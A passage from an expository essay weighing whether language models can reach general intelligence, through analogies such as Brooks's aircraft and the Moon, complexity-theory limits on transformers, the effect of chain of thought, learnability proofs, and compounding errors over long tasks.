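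Some of Dreyfus's successors have revised his objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem he identified, because they take account of context, but objects that they calculate relevance without caring about it. On this view, they can handle uncertainty, which is a matter of probabilities, but not ambiguity, which requires judgement and having something at stake. Dreyfus's claims about chess were easy to test, but it is hard to see what a system would have to do to prove this one wrong.

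### Aircraft, gunpowder and piles of rock

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses aircraft instead of a tree in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (about 2020). He compares AI research after 1956 to early flight in balloons, tethered kites and gliders, and the later arrival of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to that of an engine light enough for an aircraft. He expects present AI to change the world as much as aircraft changed war, trade and travel. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which a hundred years of improvements to aircraft will not achieve, because rockets work on different principles.

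Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. Among planets of equal density, surface gravity and escape speed are both proportional to diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, escape speed would be about 22.4 km/s. The kerosene rocket that needs a mass ratio of 42 to leave the real Earth would then need one of about 1,750, and on a planet four times as wide, about three million. The inhabitants might invent rockets and still be unable to leave, and the next new idea in AI might likewise not be enough.

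A commenter under the post pointed out that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon, but plenty to build between present AI and human-level AI. The commenter thought chemistry was a better comparison. People once believed that only a vital force could produce the substances found in living things, but chemists went on to make them, slowly, one molecule at a time.

*Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, includes more such comparisons. One reader imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who sees gunpowder weapons improving and warns that they will one day destroy whole cities. Weapons that could do so did arrive, but they depended on uranium and nuclear physics, and no gunpowder safety committee in 1400 could have done anything useful about them. Another reader described a Stone Age man who piles up rocks and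 has a vision of a modern skyscraper. No pile of rocks will become one, because a skyscraper needs steel, and nothing about iron ore suggests that it could be used to build tall towers.

Another commenter, who had done some AI research as a student, compared present learning algorithms to a tube of gunpowder, which will never get anyone to space. The commenter found these algorithms brittle and wasteful, said that people had to tune them by hand for each type of task, and admitted that none of this was proof. The point about tuning is out of date, since a single LLM now does many tasks. The physics is also doubtful, because a tube of powder open at one end is a rocket. Rockets that burn only solid fuel have put satellites into orbit since 1961, though with much better mixtures than gunpowder. It is debatable whether these are a new kind of rocket or a better version of the old one, and people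 ask much the same about LLMs with additions.

Someone replied that a pile of gunpowder will never invent the fission bomb, whereas a good enough neural network might invent a better neural network. This difference matters because a method that falls short of general intelligence could still help researchers sooner find one that reaches it. But it does not refute the claim that the first method is itself limited, and the commenter agreed that self-improvement would not be sufficient for AGI.

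Alexander complained that the choice of comparison was deciding whether people should worry about AI, since worry would have been foolish in some of the cases and justified in others. A citizen of Constantinople had no reason to fear nuclear weapons but every reason to fear large cannon, which the Ottomans brought to the city's walls in 1453. The story about gunpowder does not show whether advanced AI corresponds to the cannon or to the nuclear weapons.

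### A rocket analogy about something else

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also uses a rocket, a cannon and the Moon, but it is about aiming. The dialogue takes place in a world that has aircraft but no understanding of orbits. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. The rocket stands for a powerful AI and the Moon for what its makers want from it. The analogy therefore supports worrying about what powerful AI will do when it comes, but it provides no evidence about whether LLMs can become that powerful.

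The dialogue uses the cannon both as a method that can't reach the Moon and as a simplified model for studying orbits. Alfonso, who doubts the value of Beth's work, hears that her institute studies cannonballs and calls it "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", a play on "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for symbolic AI. Beth agrees that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She studies an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless planet because mathematicians already know how to work with cannonballs and can't yet say anything definite about rockets. She wants to know how to fire the ball so that it circles the planet forever. Fired level at orbital speed, it would skim the ground all the way round. No real gun could do this, but somebody who sees why it would work understands what an orbit is, which they will need to know to steer a rocket.

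### Brains as a case of scaling

Alexander used a different analogy to argue for scaling. He wrote that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, and even a little similar to insect brains. It seemed to him that a basic working brain acquires human intelligence when it grows. He saw AI systems in the same way, as a blob of learning ability, a plan for pointing it at a problem and a great deal of training data. OpenAI had not needed separate breakthroughs for essays, music and pictures, and AlphaZero had learnt Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm.

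One of his reservations was that people become good at chess after a few thousand games, while AI systems need vastly more, though he thought this might only mean that the human blob is bigger. He worried most about motivation and attention, which he thought were most likely to need a new idea. He estimated about a 50% chance of AGI by 2100.

The argument has some merit, because the human brain roughly tripled in size within a few million years, which is little time for a new design to evolve. But elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than people, so size alone does not explain human intelligence. Natural selection also changed the brain's wiring as it grew, so this was not scaling in the strict sense. If brains do become intelligent mainly by growing, it is more believable that some design can reach general intelligence through size, but this does not show that the transformer is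 such a design.

### What would make such an analogy sound?

Philosophers of science have developed tests for arguments from analogy. In the 1960s, Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal connections within each. Thomas Reid had argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and get their light from it, and some have moons. The similarities are real, but the Earth's moon does little to explain why the Earth has inhabitants. Hesse required that the similarities include whatever causes the feature in question, and that no essential difference between the two cases break the connection. Paul Bartha's more recent account similarly requires the arguer to state how the known features lead to the result in the familiar case, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one. Bartha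 considers an argument that meets these requirements plausible enough to take seriously, but far from proven.

The Moon analogies do well on the first half of this. An aircraft cannot fly to the Moon because its wings and engine need air, and space has none. Astronomers knew the distance and physicists knew the laws of motion, so they could calculate what the journey would require. The second half requires something in AI that corresponds to the missing air.

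| Analogy | What stops the traveller or builder | What corresponds to it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus's tree | The tree ends | Human abilities that digital computers supposedly lack |
| Brooks's aircraft | The air runs out | Not named |
| Pile of rocks | Rock is the wrong material | Not named |
| Tube of gunpowder | The fuel is too crude | Brittle learning that needs tuning for each task |

Dreyfus understood that he needed an entry in the last column. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he criticised a reviewer of British AI research for arguing mainly from past disappointments, since anyone can reply that the next programs may succeed. His own book had tried to explain why AI failed where it did. Because he offered an explanation, later events could count for or against him, and some supported him while others did not.

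Optimists' analogies also need a connection between the things they compare. Fisher and Severini recount how in 1904 the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling rate of coal output into a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to thought. Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But growth in coal output is no reason to expect thought to grow at the same rate. Alexander's argument from brains is better because brains do at least produce intelligence.

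The tree and aircraft analogies show that such barriers are possible, so steady progress by LLMs does not guarantee that they will become generally intelligent. But the analogies are no evidence about whether LLMs face such a barrier. Aircraft cannot leave the air, but there are also cases like chess, where a critic thought machines were close to a limit and they went past it.

Brooks acknowledges that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy can explain his view, but support for the view has to come from whatever led him to it. He also says that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the relevant chemistry and gravity were related. The same ignorance affects the part of the analogy he is sure of, which is that no winged aircraft will make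 the trip. People know this about real aircraft because they know where the air ends, but nobody has yet found a corresponding limit for deep learning, if there is one.

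## Can a theorem show that a neural network will never be generally intelligent?

If deep learning has a hard limit, a mathematician might be able to find it before anyone reaches it. Since the 1960s, researchers have proved that certain kinds of neural network cannot compute certain functions, whatever their weights. Most of these proofs are correct, but connecting them to the systems people build, and to general intelligence, is much harder.

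### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The best-known example comes from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The book is about perceptrons, a type of network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. The simplest perceptron is a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise.

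One linear unit cannot compute exclusive-or, the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If it could, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the four possible inputs would impose four conditions.

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. More data or longer training cannot help, because no setting of the weights satisfies all the conditions.

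A second layer solves the problem. Let unit A output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, let unit B output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, and let a final unit output 1 if A − B > 0.5.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The book's own theorems concern stronger machines than a single unit. These machines have a layer of detectors in front of the linear unit, and each detector can compute any function of the picture points it is connected to. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point. Suppose no detector is connected to more than *k* of the *n* points. Averaging the machine's weighted sum over every way of shuffling the points gives a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of black points.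 For the machine to be right every time, the polynomial must cross the threshold between 0 and 1 black points, between 1 and 2, and so on, *n* times in all. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

These results apply to machines whose detectors have a limited view and which train only their last layer, not to networks that also train their hidden layers. Specialists knew that extra layers add power, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute every logical function. But in 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden layers. Minsky and Papert's remark that adding layers would probably be sterile was therefore a guess about learning. It appeared in the same book as their theorems about what these limited machines can represent, and many readers concluded that mathematics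 had ruled out neural networks in general. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, adjusts the hidden weights too, and networks trained with it learn exclusive-or easily.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The present-day counterpart of the perceptron theorems concerns transformers, and it uses the theory of circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates with wires between them and no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under these rules:

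- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1), and all but NOT may take any number of inputs.
- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*.

Each input length has its own circuit, and in the version used here a simple program must be able to generate all of them. Otherwise the circuits could contain answers that no program can compute. Roughly speaking, TC⁰ contains the problems that a large number of simple units can solve together in a fixed number of rounds. These include adding, multiplying, sorting, counting and the odd-or-even problem that the perceptron could not solve. To solve that last problem, unit *k* outputs 1 if at least *k* inputs are 1. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones then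 gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers in one pass, without writing anything for itself to read back. Limited precision here means that each number has a few times log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of pieces of text in the input. For a million pieces, log *n* is about 20.

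The proof translates the transformer into a circuit. For each position, a layer takes a weighted average over up to *n* other positions and passes the result through a small network. A threshold circuit can add *n* such numbers in a fixed number of rounds, so each layer, and any fixed stack of layers, becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Adding layers makes the circuit deeper, but its depth still does not grow with the input. Extra precision does not seem to remove this limit either. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that if the precision stays constant as the input grows, the transformer is even weaker and can do only what circuits without MAJORITY gates can do.

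Merrill and Sabharwal connected their result to scaling. Developers can train very large transformers because the network processes all positions of a text in parallel, and any equally parallel design would probably face a similar limit. They called this a potential inherent weakness of scaling, but added that the restriction might help learning by leaving fewer possibilities to search.

### Five objects and a long series of swaps

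Five objects start in the order ABCDE, and each instruction in a list swaps the objects in two positions. The task is to find the order after *n* swaps. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, then swapping 2 and 3 gives BCADE, and then swapping 1 and 5 gives ECADB. A person with a pencil can keep going as long as they have paper, because each step requires only the latest order and the next swap.

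A transformer that answers in one pass receives all the swaps at once and has a fixed number of layers in which to combine them. With two objects this is easy, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and a threshold circuit can count. With more objects, the order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two swaps above in the opposite order gives CABDE instead of BCADE. A fixed number of rounds of counting is still enough for three or four objects, but this method fails for five, for the same algebraic reason that there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree.

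In 1989 David Barrington proved that the problem with five objects is complete for a class called NC¹. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines NC¹ as the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. "Complete" means that a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a problem about rearranging five objects. So if threshold circuits of fixed depth could track the five objects, they could solve everything in NC¹, which would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) assumes, among other things, that this problem is hard, and derives from that assumption that fixed-depth circuits would fail on randomly chosen series as well as on specially constructed ones.

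Even if the assumption is true, the length of the series matters a great deal. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so each round doubles the length it can handle. Ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 swaps, and 40 rounds for about a trillion. If a round takes two layers, a transformer with 80 layers could in principle handle a trillion swaps in one pass, which is far more than fits into any model's input. The gap is therefore one of kind only when the series can be arbitrarily long, because any fixed number of layers eventually runs out. It is one of degree for any series a user could actually type in, and a modest number of layers is enough to close it. Merrill and Sabharwal similarly warn that their limits hold for sufficiently long inputs and do not rule out success on short ones.

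### What writing down the steps changes

The theorem does not apply to a model that reads back its own output. Suppose the model writes BACDE after the first swap, BCADE after the second, and so on. At each step it has to find the latest order and the next swap, then apply one of 1,200 rules (120 possible orders times 10 possible swaps). Each step takes the same small amount of work, which a single pass can easily do. For *n* swaps the model writes *n* orders, and this text serves as a memory that a single pass does not have.

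How much chain of thought adds to a transformer's expressive power depends on how many steps the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out the main cases.

| Steps written for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little or nothing more |
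| About *n* | 1,000 | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the order of the five objects |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. P is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve, and theorists use it as a rough definition of what computers can do in practice.

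The transformer can solve every problem in P by simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes down the machine's new state, the symbol just put on the tape and the direction of movement. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the movements so far to get that position, finds the machine's last visit there, and copies the symbol written then. Simulating *t* steps of the machine therefore takes *t* steps of writing. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer in time that grows roughly with the square of the total text length, so a transformer with a chain of polynomial length can't solve problems outside P.

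Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached much the same conclusion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by having the transformer write out the values of a circuit's gates one at a time. They also trained small transformers on tasks like the one with swaps. Accuracy rose sharply when the models wrote out partial results, especially for those with few layers.

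More recent work has removed some of the idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction splits attention evenly among the best matches, which real transformers do only approximately, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can imitate any Turing machine if they can write without limit. Transformers can also gain depth without writing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers. With as many repetitions as a written chain has steps, they can do any deterministic computation that the chain can.

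These results describe what a model would do with certain weights, which the researchers chose by hand. A real model also has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. With a window of 256,000 pieces of text, a method that needs *n*² steps for an input of *n* pieces fits only if *n* is no more than about 500. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use the ability on actual puzzles.

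Still, most LLMs now write intermediate steps, so the TC⁰ theorem no longer applies to the way people usually use them. Computer scientists commonly assume, though no one has proved, that whatever a brain does could be computed in polynomial time. If that is true, some transformer that writes enough steps could compute it too, and critics would have to look for a barrier somewhere other than in what the network can represent.

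### What is still an assumption in late 2026

The claim that no one-pass transformer can track five objects through a series of any length depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹. The claim that it cannot solve systems of linear equations depends only on the weaker assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but even this was unproven when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026. Theorists have proved little more than that MAJORITY gates add power to fixed-depth circuits.

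Surveys in this field can now go out of date within weeks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) wrote that, if the proofs hold up, they represent more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades combined, but that none of them brings us closer to resolving P versus NP. His list of the results in his field, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

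On 24 November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining true and false values. The proof shows that such circuits cannot compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix, which is the determinant with its minus signs changed to plus signs, unless their size grows faster than any power of *n*. Since these circuits may be much weaker than logical ones, the result does not provide a way to separate the traditional complexity classes.

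Some limits on transformers have been proved without unproven assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite work by Chen, Peng and Wu, who proved that a left-to-right transformer with *L* layers cannot apply *L* functions one after another unless the lists of numbers it passes between layers grow in length as a power of the input length. But one more layer makes the task exponentially easier, so a slightly larger model can overcome this limit too.

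Widely trusted assumptions sometimes fail. According to the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and many theorems took this as a premise. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that it is false, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one. However, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The theorems lost their premise without any puzzle that fits in a computer becoming easier to solve. A proof that TC⁰ equals NC¹ might make just as little difference to the models in use.

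### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A network that can represent general intelligence might still have no feasible way to learn it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

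The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw examples of human behaviour on demand. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Ingenia must use these examples to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves appropriately a little more often than random choice would. The margin can be as small as 1/*n*^*d*, where *n* is the size of the description of a situation and *d* is any fixed number. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 1, Ingenia needs to beat chance by only a tenth of a percentage point.

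To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of *n*-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. A result Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 implies that telling the two cases apart is intractable under standard assumptions.

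1. Suppose Ingenia has an efficient method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats a coin, a perfect program must exist, and if it does not, there is none.
4. Ingenia's method therefore solves an intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the move from step 1 to step 2. The method in step 1 only has to work on human behaviour, but step 2 gives it strings and labels from any source that a fast program can sample. A method could learn how people behave and fail completely on such strings. If the method has to work on every such source, the argument is valid, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything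 that is easy to compute, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows how flawed the proof is by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures. The mathematics stays the same, but the proof would then show that no one can train a network to classify those photographs, which researchers did in 2012. It would also show that no one can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

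However, a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. Logic puzzles are hard in the worst case, but those with at most two variables in each clause are easy. Some sources of data are known to defeat learning. If a cryptographic function scrambles the strings to produce the labels, no efficient method will find the pattern. But nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that, and it has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, have to follow the rules of chess.

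Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is that it would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and none exists. A proof could instead use a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn, since people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones. The second obstacle is that people usually do this on paper, and the task may become much easier to learn if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the method is certain to fail, but for an uninteresting reason. The third obstacle is that every learning method favours some patterns over others, and one that happens to favour the patterns in human behaviour could succeed where an unguided search would fail.

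Guerzhoy claims only that this proof fails to show that human behaviour is unlearnable, not that human behaviour is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke. It cites the proof and Guerzhoy's criticism as a case where stating an argument formally helps to expose its flaws.

### Would the theorem rule out people too?

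If the theorem applied to all efficient learning, it would apply to children. A child who grows up in Lyon hears at most a few hundred million words, yet learns to match how people there speak and act far better than chance. LLMs also seem to meet something like Ingenia's low standard of doing better than chance. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible next pieces of text picks the one a person wrote far more often than one time in 100,000.

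A defender of the theorem could answer that a child does not start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain. That is true, but it implies that the right built-in preferences make the problem tractable, and engineers can build preferences into AI systems too. It also moves the question to evolution, which produced the brain by trial and error. If evolution counts as an efficient search, then an efficient search has already produced human intelligence. Otherwise, an inefficient search can produce intelligence given a planet and a few billion years, and the claim about AI becomes one about how much time and resources it would need.

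A better answer is that evolution selected for survival and had no examples of human behaviour to match. Ingenia's task is to reproduce a particular pattern of behaviour, so evolution is not a counterexample. But this defence makes the theorem less relevant to AGI. A system does not have to behave like a person to do nearly any intellectual task that a person can, and reinforcement learning, like evolution, does not need human examples to copy.

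### An argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, with or without computers. Their argument does not depend on circuits or learning theory. It rests partly on the claim that people act in non-ergodic environments, where even a long record of the past is not a reliable sample of the future.

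Sceptics also reject optimists' appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. The sceptics have a point, because the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It does not limit how many weights the network needs or ensure that training will find them.

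Landgrebe and Smith's own argument has a gap of a similar size. If no model can predict in detail what a person will do, then no machine can duplicate a particular person, but general intelligence does not require that. People cannot predict one another in detail either, and they live in the same changing, non-ergodic world with limited memories and imperfect models. To reach their conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that people cope with such a world by means that no machine could use.

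### What a decisive theorem would contain

A theorem that settled the dispute would have to cover the systems people build. For LLMs, that means models trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning that write out their steps and read them back. Such models can in principle compute anything in P, so a theorem about what they can compute would have to show that general intelligence is beyond practical computation altogether, which would leave open how brains achieve it. A theorem about what models learn looks more promising. It would need to concern a particular training procedure and particular data. The causal hierarchy theorem does this in part, by limiting what observations alone can reveal about the effects of actions.

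Unlike exclusive-or, general intelligence has several loose definitions rather than an exact one. A mathematician could avoid this problem by proving that the method fails at one exactly defined task that any general intelligence must be able to do. But the task must really be necessary. Hardly anyone could follow a thousand swaps of five objects at a glance, for example, but people who need a pencil to follow them are still generally intelligent, and the same standard should apply to a model that can follow them only by writing.

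The proof should also assume realistic conditions. The data should be structured like real-world data, the inputs should have lengths that occur in practice, and the system should be allowed about as many mistakes as a competent person makes. If a proof holds only for "sufficiently large" inputs, it should include a calculation of how large, as Szeider's does for the logic puzzles. Engineers between the wars could calculate the airspeed at which a given propeller would stop working well. A comparable result for LLMs would specify a model size, a task and an input length at which the model must fail, and none of the theorems above does that for a model that writes out its steps.

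## Do small errors make long tasks impossible for language models?

A model that writes out its steps can compute far more than one that answers in a single pass, but every step is also a chance to go wrong. Yann LeCun thinks this is enough to doom autoregressive LLMs, meaning those that write one piece of text at a time. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) drew all possible texts as a branching tree in which the correct answers occupy one small part. If each new piece has a probability *e* of leaving that part, and no later piece leads back to it, an answer *n* pieces long is correct with probability

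*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide. At a New York University seminar in September 2025, he repeated that autoregressive LLMs are doomed, according to PPC Land.

### How fast the odds fall

At an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. For an error rate of *e* per step, the success rate falls to half at the length *n* where (1 − *e*)ⁿ = ½. Solving for *n* gives ln ½ / ln(1 − *e*), or roughly 0.69/*e* when *e* is small.

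| Error per step | Steps at which success falls to half | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can manage. If its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, the model can manage tasks twice as long, and a rise to 99.75% doubles the length again. On a test made of single steps, the same gains would seem to show diminishing returns.

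For any error rate *e* above zero, the probability of success approaches zero as tasks get longer. That would be a difference in kind if general intelligence required flawless work of unlimited length, but people can't do that either. For any given length, a small enough *e* makes success likely. LeCun's argument therefore holds only if *e* cannot fall below some minimum above zero, and the formula does not imply such a minimum.

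### What the formula leaves out

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford site, accepts the algebra but examines whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to correct. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption.

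Errors that cluster in some tasks lower the completion rate less than the formula implies. If a model makes no errors on half of all tasks and errs at 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about half of all 1,000-step tasks instead of one in 23,000.

Repairing errors makes an even larger difference. When a program fails a test, the model that wrote it can fix the bug and run the test again. If correct work goes wrong at 1% of steps, and each step after an error has a 20% chance of fixing it, the work eventually goes wrong as often as it recovers. At that point, 0.01 times the share of time the work is right equals 0.2 times the share of time it is wrong, so it is right about 95% of the time, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. This requires errors that somebody or something can notice and undo, which rules out a payment to the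 wrong account.

### Voting on every step

Engineers can also stop many errors before they spread by having the model attempt each step three times and taking the majority answer. If the attempts are independent and each has an error probability *e* of 1%, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 0.03%. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 74% of the time, but takes three times as much work. With five attempts per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

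Voting cannot correct mistakes that all the attempts share. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from steps that the model misunderstands in the same way every time, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. Three votes per step remove nearly all the other errors but leave these, so about 0.5% of steps still go wrong and the 1,000-step task succeeds only 0.6% of the time. Even a thousand votes per step would not raise the success rate above 0.7%. Clustering of errors within a task therefore helps a model that works alone, but errors shared by all the voters set a minimum for *e* that voting cannot lower.

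### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of having made no mistakes fall below 50% within 15 turns.

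To find out why the error rate rose, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When every earlier total was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, though models with more than 200 billion weights largely avoided this loss. The more wrong totals the record contained, the further accuracy fell, and using a larger model did not solve this problem. A likely reason is that a network trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. LeCun's formula is too optimistic here because it assumes that earlier errors do not make later ones more likely.

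The problem did disappear in Qwen3 models that had learnt through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. At turn 100, they were just as accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of plausible continuation, or because these models no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The task is artificial, and the models date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues present the weaknesses they found as facts about current LLMs, not inherent properties of transformers.

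### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, it takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. Leading models of 2025 reliably solved it with five or six disks, which take at least 31 and 63 moves, but their success rate collapsed with more disks.

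In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to the model for each move, giving it a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It then passes the new position to the next call. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

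In the worst case, where all wrong votes agree, the chance that a wrong answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is about (*e*/(1 − *e*))^*k*, where *e* is the error rate of a single vote. At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly the model's rate when its replies were short, a lead of three votes reduces this chance to one in a billion. Each extra vote divides it by a thousand, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

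Voting helps more when it happens often. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. If a model takes 1,000 steps at a 1% error rate before a vote, hardly any of its answers will be right, so there is seldom a correct one to choose. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

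Shared errors occurred even in this simple puzzle. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when MAKER accepted rambling or badly formatted replies. Discarding such replies removed some of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

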